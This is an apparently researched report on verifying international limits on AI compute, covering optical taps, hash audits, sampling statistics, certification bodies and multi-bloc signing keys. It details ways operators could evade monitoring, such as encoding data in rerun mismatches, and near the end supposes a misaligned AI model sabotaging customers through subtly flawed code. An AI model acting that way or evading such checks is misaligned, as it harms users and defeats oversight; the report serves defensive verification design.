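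The host's and the inspector's checks of a measuring device make each other harder. The host may want to take the device apart, which would give it a chance to tamper with it. Under New START, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and stored it between visits. That equipment did not measure the inside of a warhead. An inspector who examined an information barrier after use might find secret readings in its memory.

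The device can work in two ways. In the attribute approach, it checks whether the object meets agreed criteria, such as containing more than a set amount of plutonium. Tighter criteria exclude more decoys but reveal more about the weapon. In the template approach, the device compares the object's readings with those of a known warhead, which inspectors might choose at random from a deployed missile. The device then has to store that warhead's readings, which are secret.

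American researchers began work on such a system in the late 1980s. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed another between 1996 and 2002. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that this effort lost political momentum while questions about authenticating the equipment remained open. Britain and Norway then built a device around a simple microcontroller and published its design. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed these and other prototypes and found that all relied on fairly complex hardware or software, including one that ran a version of Windows XP. It concluded that no system had ever satisfied both host and inspector.

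Their own device uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. Nobody designing a chip in the 1970s could plausibly have planned a backdoor for a warhead detector that did not exist, and enthusiasts have since mapped the whole circuit. The device records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes and sorts them into 12 energy bands. For each band it calculates

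(measured count − expected count)² / expected count

A band with 10,200 counts instead of 10,000 contributes 4. The device adds the 12 results and rejects the object if the total exceeds a provisional threshold of 100.

Kütt and Glaser measured a reference item and a slightly different one 150 times each, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. But the items were small laboratory sources of cobalt and caesium, not weapons material. The circuit boards that connect the detector are also new, and a host could hide a modern chip inside an old chip's casing. The researchers planned to use X-ray microscopy to look for such substitutions, which is far more practical for a chip with a few thousand large transistors than for an AI accelerator.

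Other physicists have tried to remove digital electronics from the sensitive part of the measurement. In a scheme by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, the host preloads detectors with a secret pattern of counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test, so a host who loads them to favour a decoy risks exposure. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports laboratory experiments that confirmed key parts of the idea.

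A more recent experiment, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), used analogue circuits because nobody can yet completely inspect a digital chip with features smaller than a micrometre. Uranium foils placed in the beam disguised the object's composition. The experiment rejected a depleted uranium decoy and accepted genuine highly enriched uranium.

*Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) proposes tracking warheads mostly without measuring them. Each warhead would receive a cryptographic identifier, and its owner would exchange hashed records of its movements. This is easier for armed forces to accept, but it does not show that an object was a warhead when it entered the system.

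### Following one request through an AI data centre

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, advises against trying to build processors that two rival states both trust, citing dopant changes as one reason. Cankaya proposes instead that each state process the same data on its own computers and check the other's results.

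The basic component is an optical splitter, which gives each side a copy of the traffic. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two optical fibres so that light entering one comes out of both. The splitter has no electronics to tamper with.

Suppose a customer asks the approved model at the imagined data centre to summarise a contract. The details below come from the working paper and from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which gives a fuller design for the equipment on the wire.

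1. The site's gateway decrypts the request and sends it towards a group of a few hundred accelerators. Their only link to the outside is a monitored fibre.
2. A device on the link, called an active warden, overwrites parts of each data packet's header in which somebody could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message. If a header field needs an unpredictable number, the two sides generate one jointly, and both can check through splitters that the warden uses it.
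3. The verifier's network tap receives a copy of the traffic and computes a hash for each group of packets. It cannot be reprogrammed, and it does not interpret the contents.
4. The accelerators write the summary, which goes out over the same link and receives the same treatment.
5. The tap sends its hashes out of the building. A splitter gives the operator a copy, and the operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The operator's own repeater then turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier's equipment confirm that the repeater did not change the hashes.
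6. The operator keeps the original traffic and lists which hashes belong to which request.
7. Weeks later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, including those for the contract, and sends its choice into a sealed room at the site over a one-way link.
8. The operator supplies the stored traffic, the model's weights and the settings it used. Three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, all receive the same data.
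9. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the model on the contract again, and compares the new summary with the recorded one. It also checks that the model is on the approved list.
10. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves over a link with the same safeguards as the one for the hashes, and both sides see it.

If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches the hashes, it fails the audit. A different summary may mean cheating or a technical fault, so it leads to an investigation. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room, and both sides investigate the disagreement.

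The verifier's tap handles customers' unencrypted messages, so the operator watches everything the tap sends. Hashes hide the messages well unless the verifier can guess the exact contents and check the guess by hashing it. Hashing packets in larger groups makes guessing harder. Cankaya leaves the two sides to agree on the group size.

Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for even one state to check fully. Each side would therefore use a small, simple computer that it trusts to control an ordinary accelerator. The small computer would send the accelerator the request but withhold the recorded answer, so a compromised accelerator could not copy that answer to fake a match.

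### What the two states still inspect together

Both states still have to examine the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. Inspectors can check a splitter under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory. A one-way link has a laser but no light detector at the sending end, and a detector but no laser at the receiving end. The operator can also monitor the fibre for light travelling the wrong way.

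Each government could evaluate its own devices in its own laboratories, as it already does for its secret communications, so no laboratory would have to convince both governments that a processor is clean. A joint certification body would mostly certify glass, lasers, walls and cables, which would make its technical work much easier.

The main remaining difficulty is securing the enclosures. The design works only if no data can bypass the taps, for example by radio or through the power supply. Guards and sensors would have to monitor the building continuously, including who enters and what they touch, which is a large task for 20,000 accelerators. The sealed room might hold only three racks, but it needs stricter protection because the verifier's computers there handle the model's weights. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter, and the key to the encrypted weights is only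 256 bits long.

An operator could also smuggle data out in ordinary answers. Small rounding differences between computers sometimes change a word when an auditor reruns a model, so the auditor may have to tolerate a few mismatches. A dishonest operator could choose those mismatches to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word), or 40 megabits a second from 200,000 busy accelerators. At the same rate per accelerator, the imagined site could send out four megabits a second, four times its cap on outbound traffic. Sending out a secretly trained two-terabyte model would then take 46 days.

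The remedy is to make reruns exact. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for its V4 model that gives identical results no matter how the operator groups requests. Fake hardware failures are a much smaller concern, because an operator who chose when to cut off answers could send only about 1,000 bits a day from a site with 200,000 accelerators.

### How many requests to check

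Suppose a share p of the site's requests break the rules, and the verifier checks n requests at random. The chance that every check passes is

(1 − p)^n

The verifier can be 95 percent confident that p is below the value that makes this chance 5 percent. For small p, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If 300 checks all pass, the verifier can therefore be 95 percent confident that the share of bad requests is below about 1 percent. The number of checks needed for a given percentage does not depend on how many requests the site handles.

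As with the sampled chips, a check may miss a violation. If it detects each violation with probability d, the limit rises to about 3/(nd).

| Checks, all passed | Every violation recognised | Half recognised | One in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

Extra checks will not catch a kind of violation that the auditing software always misses, just as extra microscope inspections will not find a trojan that microscopes cannot see. Using different software on each of the three clusters helps, and so does keeping the records, since the verifier can search old traffic again with better tools.

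If the site handles 1.7 billion requests a day, even 1 percent is 17 million, more than enough to help someone plan an attack. Random checks are better at catching a state that cheats for months. If one request in 1,000 is bad and the verifier checks 300 a day, it has a 26 percent chance of finding one on the first day and a 95 percent chance within ten days. Cankaya relies on this for deterrence. A state that wants to stay in the treaty will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds what it would gain.

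The 3/n rule also requires that no check fails. If one check in 300 fails, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, even if a technical fault caused it.

### Objections to the draft

Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism, and several readers responded. One argued that exact recomputation would require every piece of software in the data centre to behave identically each time, and that a single update could break this. Cankaya replied that widely used software already gives identical results when it runs a finished model under fixed conditions. Cankaya had tested this across different hardware. The critic accepted the point for finished models but not for training, in which every step depends on the previous one and an auditor cannot easily recheck a few steps in isolation.

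The author agreed that training is a different problem. The plan would start by checking the use of finished models and rely on tests of newly trained ones until methods for checking training are ready. This leaves a significant gap for two states that want to limit training, because the taps make it hard to get the results of secret training out of the building but do not detect the training itself.

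Memory checks might help. The verifier could have the operator fill a group of accelerators with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. If the operator returns them fast enough, the memory has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling a group's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its disks would take several hours.

False alarms are a more serious weakness. Checking whether a model is on an approved list gives a definite answer, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone build a weapon takes judgement. The draft would leave such decisions to AI inspectors, which will sometimes be wrong. A critic pointed out that a cheater's violations could pass as false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms.

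Suppose the verifier checks 10,000 requests a day and honest traffic sets off an alarm in 0.1 percent of checks, or about 300 times a month. A cheater whose bad requests make up 0.03 percent of the traffic would add about 90 alarms. That increase is too large to be chance, but the verifier would notice it only if it already knew the honest alarm rate. If that rate could just as well be 0.13 percent, 390 alarms would look normal.

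Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and proposes thorough testing before deployment, followed by an agreed procedure that reveals more information at each stage until the cause is clear. The draft leaves the procedure to negotiators, which is a weak answer because no procedure can reliably identify cheating if nobody has measured how often the detector is wrong.

Another reader noted that a government could build a data centre the verifier did not know about. The author agreed that this is an important problem, but considered it more political than technical and left it out of the design. Chip registers and location checks address part of it.

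The last objection concerns a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could do harm through permitted channels, for example by writing subtly flawed code for a customer. The traffic would match its hashes, and a rerun would produce the same code. The threat of punishment might not deter the model, since it may not care what happens after it is caught. The draft's threat model includes only governments and companies. The stored traffic could help investigators trace what the model had done, but only after the harm.

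### Other layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The design in the draft belongs mainly to the second layer, but it does not need network taps that both sides have vetted. The other layers could cover some of its gaps.

| Layer | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
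| Security features in AI chips | Detailed records of work inside the accelerators | Both states must trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | If placed between accelerators, evidence of work whose results never leave the site | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of how busy the accelerators are, to compare with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
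| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of secret work or undeclared sites | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts that point to a violation | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence of undeclared sites | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The last three layers matter most for hidden data centres, and states could start using them with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers have made much more progress. Harack and colleagues favour a similar combination of simple monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre for the checks. They think it is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

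### What researchers have built

Network taps are ordinary commercial products. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to record traffic on its Frankfurt network. Taps for use between rival states are much less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their device in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre. In 2020 researchers at Rice University built an active warden that could keep up with such a link, but they assumed that a single owner would trust it.

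The British engineering company Amodo Design has begun early experiments with memory wiping and is studying how to tap faster links inside data centres. It is unclear how the verifier's equipment could raise an alarm if the operator tampered with it, since the operator controls the building. Neither design paper reports an attack by outside testers, and Cankaya and colleagues call for specialists in computer and physical security to attempt one.

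By one estimate, a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The demonstration would need only the device, one server running a model and another to check the results. Two governments could each pay for a copy and ask their own intelligence agencies to try to break it.

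## How an international certification body could be run

Two rival states must jointly approve splitters, one-way links and enclosures even if their design avoids shared chips. If they use a guarantee processor, they would also have to approve its chip design, its factory and ongoing software updates. Someone has to do this work for as long as the agreement lasts, on behalf of governments that each have a motive to cheat.

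Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, take no position on whether an international institution should do the certifying. They think institutions are most valuable when three or more states have to follow a complicated procedure together. Two states might manage with joint teams of inspectors.

### Seven jobs

A certification body would have seven separate jobs, and a hostile member or company could try to corrupt any of them.

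| Job | Who could hold it | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Engineers from every bloc, working in public | A member slips in an unexplained number, like the points in Dual_EC_DRBG |
| Accrediting laboratories | Central staff, using published test scores | Members trade favours to keep one another's weak laboratories on the list |
| Testing products | National laboratories, drawn by lot | A government tells its laboratory to overlook a flaw |
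| Issuing and withdrawing certificates | A small board that did not test the product | A large contributor threatens to stop paying |
| Overseeing factories | Resident inspectors from each bloc | The host country's security service recruits an inspector |
| Approving software updates | Blocs that each hold a signing key | One bloc withholds its signature, or several collude |
| Handling newly found flaws | A small team with a fixed deadline for publication | An official on loan from a member state sends the report home early |

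Dividing the work among separate organizations limits the damage from any one failure, because if one laboratory overlooks a flaw, another laboratory or a factory inspection may still catch it. Software updates are the exception. A malicious update replaces code that the laboratories have already tested, so whoever controls updates can undo everyone else's work.

The body could inspect products and sites itself, or it could check that national regulators inspect them properly, as international organisations do in aviation and shipping. Harack and colleagues expect the inspecting state to prefer direct inspection, because it gives more reliable information, and the inspected state to prefer its own regulator as a go-between. States can also send experts to review one another, as do members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

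### Instruments that the inspected state also uses

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Modern nuclear plants are so automated that good measuring equipment is expensive and sits deep inside the process, so the agency sometimes shares instruments with the plant's operator or the national authority. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the conditions for sharing them.

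A deputy director general must approve each arrangement. Experts analyse how someone could defeat the instrument when the agency first authorises it, and again for the place where it will operate. The equipment stays inside sealed enclosures that reveal tampering, and the operator may not open them without agency staff present, even after a breakdown. The agency approves and installs every software patch. The equipment must also authenticate its data cryptographically before anyone could alter it.

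Tolk and Zendel assume a much stronger attacker than the one assumed in an ordinary Common Criteria evaluation. The attacker knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make an exact counterfeit of an enclosure damaged in an attack. Partners sometimes ask why the agency does not trust them. The trust they want would often let them change the equipment or the data, so the agency has to treat them as potential adversaries unless its director general orders otherwise.

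The agency should not share a measurement until the operator has made its declaration. Suppose a container holds 100 kilograms of nuclear material and a scale with a small random error shows 99.2. An operator who sees that reading before declaring can declare 99.2 kilograms and take the other 0.8, and the records will agree.

Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, describe a device that gives inspectors a byte-by-byte copy of an instrument's signal, taken as close to the sensor as possible, without disturbing the plant. Engineers tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear site. Finch and colleagues suggest sharing equipment at plants that pack spent fuel for burial, because the weights and movements of containers there are unlikely to be secret. The optical splitters proposed for AI data centres follow the same principle, but the traffic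 they copy is far more sensitive.

An AI inspection body could adopt most of these rules, but probably not the one on patches. A nuclear operator can let the agency install new software on a scale because the scale only measures weight. An AI data centre operator would be letting foreign code run beside its model, so it would want to read the code, compile it and be able to refuse it.

### Testing the laboratories with unknown samples

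The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) needs laboratories whose results the United States, Russia, China and Iran will all take seriously. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories from 24 states as of March, including two each from the United States, China and Russia and one from Iran. A laboratory must normally take a test every calendar year. To stay on the list in good standing, it needs at least two A's and a B in its last three tests.

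Participants receive six samples and have 15 days to analyse them and report, according to Atas, who heads a Turkish laboratory. In the latest test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, the organisers added seven chemicals for the laboratories to find. The OPCW (2026) gave an A to 12 of the 25 regular participants, a B to eight, a C to three and a D to two. Both Russian laboratories, both Chinese ones, the Iranian one, Britain's Porton Down and America's Lawrence Livermore found all seven. A Hungarian military laboratory also named all seven but got a D, because its data did not support any of them. A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not there fails the test, so it cannot protect itself by listing everything it suspects.

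The laboratories also help to run the tests. A South Korean laboratory prepared the latest samples and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the results. Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* describes how the British defence laboratory helped to prepare an earlier round. A laboratory that makes a mistake has to explain it in writing before entering the next test. Four laboratories on the March list were temporarily suspended. The published grades suggest that they were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, because no other laboratories on the list had received a C or a D since 2023.

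A certification body could test chip laboratories in the same way. It would send each laboratory a set of chips, some of them secretly altered, and count the changes it missed and its false alarms. The German researchers who hid 40 changes in chip design files ran a similar test. Publishing the scores would also let buyers tell a thorough laboratory from a lenient one, which they can't do from Common Criteria certificates.

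These tests measure a laboratory's skill, but a laboratory that finds every planted change could still conceal a real one if its government asked. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this by requiring at least two designated laboratories to analyse a sample removed from an inspected site. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not publicly disclose which laboratories work on a given case, making it harder to put pressure on them.

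Assigning laboratories to products by lottery also helps. Suppose 25 laboratories are in good standing and one government controls two of them. If the body draws two at random for each product, the chance of drawing both of that government's laboratories is 2/25 × 1/24, or one in 300. But if ten of the 25 belong to allies who would cover for one another, the chance that both come from that group is 10/25 × 9/24, or 15 percent. Drawing a third laboratory reduces the chance that all of them come from the group to about 5 percent. Drawing one laboratory from each rival bloc would be better, because a flaw would then go unreported only if every laboratory either missed it or hid it.

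The maker would pay its fee to the certification body and have no say in which laboratories examined the product, so it could not look for a lenient one. However, its design would go to laboratories in several blocs, and any of those laboratories could leak it.

### A signing key that people use in public

The domain name system is the internet's address book. Since 2010 its top level, called the root, has carried digital signatures that let computers detect forged entries. The signatures all trace back to one key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, keeps this key and uses it in ceremonies usually held four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

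1. A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign, the US company that maintains the root's records, sends ICANN a file of the public keys that it will use in the next quarter, as CircleID (2023) describes.
2. Staff from both organisations meet outside auditors and Trusted Community Representatives, who are volunteers from the internet community in many countries. Each of the two sites has seven representatives with cards that activate the equipment, and at least three of them must attend.
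3. They switch on the device that holds the key. It is never connected to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).
4. The staff follow a published script and note every departure from it. One representative, writing for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, described a recent ceremony as the first in two years without any.
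5. The device signs the file while anyone who wishes to can watch a live broadcast (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* also invites a few observers into the room).

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* contains the public records of the August 2026 ceremony: the annotated script, recordings from three cameras, the signing log, a copy of the signing computer's operating system with its hash, and a certificate showing that critical parts of two old devices had been destroyed.

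Changing the key takes years. According to Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, the organisers postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because early data suggested that some systems did not have the new key. The pandemic forced representatives to attend remotely in 2021. The organisers then had to abandon a key they generated in 2023 because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the devices that held it. The second change took place on 11 October 2026, and ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Some systems reported problems, which ICANN was still assessing.

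The ceremony works well partly because the decision is simple. Everyone can read the file, and afterwards anyone can check that the signatures match it. The witnesses do not have to decide whether the contents are safe, which is the difficult part of approving a software update. But they cannot see inside the device that holds the key, so they rely on its certificate. Both sites are also in the United States, in Virginia and California, so a single government could seize them.

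Rival blocs could avoid that last problem if each held a key on its own territory and used it in a public ceremony. A public record of every signature would make it harder for a bloc to approve one version openly and another in secret.

### Who should belong

A club of allies is the easiest body to set up. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University promotes a trusted-technology standard that bases trust on democratic values and the rule of law as well as on the product itself. Its namesake, Keith Krach, led the US government's 2020 Clean Network campaign to keep Chinese companies out of other countries' telecoms networks. Members of such a club can agree on rules quickly and share intelligence about suppliers, so it suits a Polish ministry choosing a router. But it gives China no reason to trust claims about an American chip. It also does not fully protect members from each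 other, since the CIA used Crypto AG's machines to read allies' messages as well as adversaries'.

A neutral body open to all, like the IAEA or the OPCW, can produce results that every side takes seriously. But its staff could still be influenced by their nationalities, families and future careers. Harack and colleagues mention controls on people who see an inspected operator's secrets, ranging from a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company to living at an isolated site. They also describe a dilemma for any such institution, which must be open enough for its members to trust it without leaking what it learns.

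Harack and colleagues apply neutrality mainly to a physical site, a data centre in a third country that both states would inspect and monitor. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to erase or even destroy its computers if someone attacked the site. Having several centres in different countries would stop any one host from threatening a shutdown to win concessions. They think construction could plausibly begin at once, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution, and they regard the feasibility of neutral centres as a major uncertainty for AI verification.

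An open body can also get stuck waiting for its most powerful members, as the Trustless Computing Association's neutrality rule would have allowed.

A certification body would depend less on goodwill if rival blocs checked each other. In Aarne and Petrie's plan, the blocs would watch the factory, supply overlapping parts, and have their intelligence agencies look for cheating. Smaller states could act together as one more approver of updates. But signing keys can't stop a country with its own factories from making chips without a guarantee processor, so if members disagree about which chips need one, they would have to keep renegotiating the definition.

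Dividing the work between neutral staff and rival blocs looks most workable. Neutral staff could run the laboratory tests, the lottery and the register of certificates, where published scores make cheating visible. Rival blocs should control the factory checks and the signing keys, where a single corrupt official could do the most damage.

### How many signatures an update needs

Suppose there are five blocs, each with its own signing key. If an update needs all five signatures, a malicious update cannot get through unless every bloc either agrees to it or loses control of its key. But any bloc can hold up an urgent repair, perhaps to win a concession on something else. If three signatures are enough, one or two blocs cannot block a repair, but any three can impose an update on the other two.

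In general, if an update needs k signatures out of n, the number of blocs that must refuse in order to block it is

n − k + 1

If k of n blocs must sign, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block approval. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which is one too few. When three of five blocs must sign, for example, two refusals still leave three blocs that can sign.

Suppose each bloc has a 5 percent chance of signing a particular malicious update, either on purpose or because someone has stolen its key, and a 10 percent chance of failing to sign an urgent repair in time.

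| Signatures needed | Refusals that block a repair | Chance that the malicious update passes | Chance that the repair is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The table assumes that the blocs act independently, which they would not. If three of the five are close allies, a three-signature rule gives the other two no protection. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the major states to insist on a veto, and their basic design requires every approver's signature. They acknowledge the drawback that a new restriction has to wait until the approver least worried about AI accepts it.

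A guarantee processor cannot distinguish new rules from repairs, because a file labelled as a repair could also remove a limit. Requiring five signatures for new rules but only three for repairs would therefore not work. Published source code, reproducible builds and formal proofs would let every bloc check a genuine repair quickly, leaving fewer excuses for delay.

Another compromise would be to require four signatures, including one from the bloc where the device operates. No group of foreign governments could then force software on a country's own accelerators. A bloc that refused to sign a repair would delay it only on its own territory, where inspectors could see from the attestation reports that the devices were running the old version. However, the factory would have to install different signature rules for each destination, and moving an accelerator abroad would be more complicated.

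### Expiry dates and fallback rules

A guarantee processor would run each software version only for a limited time, so that operators have to install the next one. A bloc could then shut down everybody's accelerators by refusing to sign any replacement. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require fewer approvers to extend the life of the current version than to approve a new one.

A bloc could exploit extensions by publicly agreeing to stricter rules and then secretly signing an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, and so does making devices report which version they run. But an operator might falsely claim that chips it had moved to a secret site were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each bloc's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that the bloc could not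 approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

The worst case is a bloc that has found a flaw and is already exploiting it. Suppose version 7 lets an operator hide training runs, version 8 fixes this, and all five blocs must sign version 8, but the cheating bloc refuses. If the others extend version 7, the cheating continues. If they let it expire, their own accelerators stop, while the cheater's may keep running because that bloc has already escaped the controls. Aarne and Petrie think that fear of such a one-sided failure could lead key states to reject enforced rules altogether. Requiring only four signatures would stop a lone cheater from blocking the fix, but not a cheater with an ally among the other blocs.

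Fallback rules would reduce the harm from a deadlock. When a version expires, the device would return to a permanent, restrictive set of rules that allows small computations and perhaps the use of models the blocs have already approved. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take those uses away. Hospitals and banks could keep running their AI systems while the governments argued, and only work on new frontier models would stop. However, the first devices probably could not support such rules, and a flaw in permanent rules would be hard to fix.

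Another option is a ratchet, in which rules can only become looser. Users would have no reason to fear future updates, but nobody could make them install a security fix.

### Flaws that members would rather keep

The body would learn about flaws in devices that guard its members' most important secrets, and its members' intelligence agencies collect such flaws. The American NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool that exploited it. After the tool leaked in 2017, attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted hospitals across England. Rules that the White House published that year govern how US officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. In China, a 2021 regulation requires makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers believe the Ministry of State Security sees the reports.

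A promise to report flaws only to the body, as the Trustless Computing Association proposed, could therefore conflict with a member's own law. Telling every member at once removes the advantage of being the only one to know, but it gives each agency a flaw it can exploit until operators install the repair. Some exposure is unavoidable if several blocs have to approve updates, because their engineers must understand a repair before they sign it. The body can shorten the exposure by circulating the flaw and the finished repair together, requiring signatures within days, and having the old version expire soon afterwards.

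The signing rules also give agencies a reason to disclose flaws. An agency that keeps a flaw in an ordinary product secret can still quietly protect its own government's machines. It could not do this with a guarantee processor, because any repair would need the other blocs' signatures and would reveal the flaw. Until the agency disclosed the flaw, its own country's accelerators would be exposed to anyone else who found it. If someone else had a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, the chance within a year would be 72 percent, and AI models that search for flaws are probably raising the chance of such discoveries. A government that plans to cheat soon may still accept the risk.

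Outside researchers can add to the pressure against hoarding flaws. Harack and colleagues favour open development with large cash prizes for anyone who finds a flaw. Paying only the first person to report a flaw gives researchers a reason to report it at once. Agencies can usually outbid such prizes, so the prizes will not stop hoarding, but they shorten the time a hoarded flaw stays useful.

The IAEA's approach is the safest starting point. Tolk and Zendel assume that the inspected state may know about unpublished flaws. A certification body could assume the same of every member and require at least two layers of protection from different blocs, so that one secret flaw would not be enough to defeat the whole system.

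### Paying for the body and leaving it

Inspection bodies' budgets tend to grow more slowly than their workloads. Finch and colleagues note that the IAEA's budget has not kept pace with the growing number of facilities it inspects. Funding a body through fixed contributions from governments also gives the largest contributors leverage over it. The United States had been paying 22 percent of UNESCO's budget but stopped in 2011 after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member.

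Income from a levy on hardware would grow with the body's workload. A one percent levy on a $30,000 accelerator is $300, so the imagined data centre would pay $6 million for its 20,000 accelerators, and a million accelerators a year would bring in $300 million. A few companies make nearly all these chips, so they too could threaten to withhold money. The body would need enough in reserve to operate for a year or two without its biggest payer.

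Members might also leave. North Korea has refused IAEA monitoring since 2002, apart from a partial return between 2007 and 2009. Hiroshima for Peace quotes the agency as saying it has had no access to any site there since April 2009. A country that left a certification body would keep both its detailed knowledge of the devices and any devices on its territory.

A departing member would also take its signing key. If updates need all five signatures, one departure would stop repairs for everybody. Harack and colleagues similarly note that destroying one of the five keys required for operating licences would prevent any further licences. The members could agree in advance that the other four may replace a key if its holder has not replied for, say, 90 days. That rule would also let four members push out the fifth by pretending that it had not answered, so the requests and replies should be public.

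States could issue the licences that keep each other's accelerators running, so a state that left the agreement would lose the use of its chips when its last licence ran out. Harack and colleagues compare this mutual vulnerability to nuclear deterrence. If each state instead issued its own licences under the other's observation, it could leave without penalty. States could also move part of their computing power to neutral centres, which they would lose by leaving.

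Aarne and Petrie ask when a state would do better to break an agreement and race its rival to dominance in AI. A simplified version of their calculation gives today's balance of power a value of 1, winning the race a value of 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe a value of 0. If the first to break the agreement has a 75 percent chance of winning, and c is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, then breaking it is worth

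0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c)

This is less than 1 once c exceeds about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent that Aarne and Petrie give. They also think an agreement in which devices only report would probably be more stable than one in which devices enforce the rules. If reporting reveals cheating, the other side can drop its own limits the same day. Under enforced rules, it would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips, and the cheater's lead would grow in the meantime.

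### Political openings in late 2026

That calculation depends on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is, and in late 2026 leaders disagreed openly about the danger. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain leads the group in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027.

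According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would have four parts: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent expert checks, and use of AI for the public good. None mentions chips, secure hardware or inspections of one state by another. The expert checks come closest, but they concern how companies manage risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute told the prime minister in a letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

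The United States is the main obstacle. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American counterpart of the British institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute receives.

The G20 is a reasonable place to seek agreement on a certification body, because the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union all belong to it. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI governance never used the language of rivalry. That is weak evidence of cooperation, since diplomats remove such language from joint statements and the group's AI principles are not binding. The G20 has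 no permanent staff, so it could commission a certification body but not run one.

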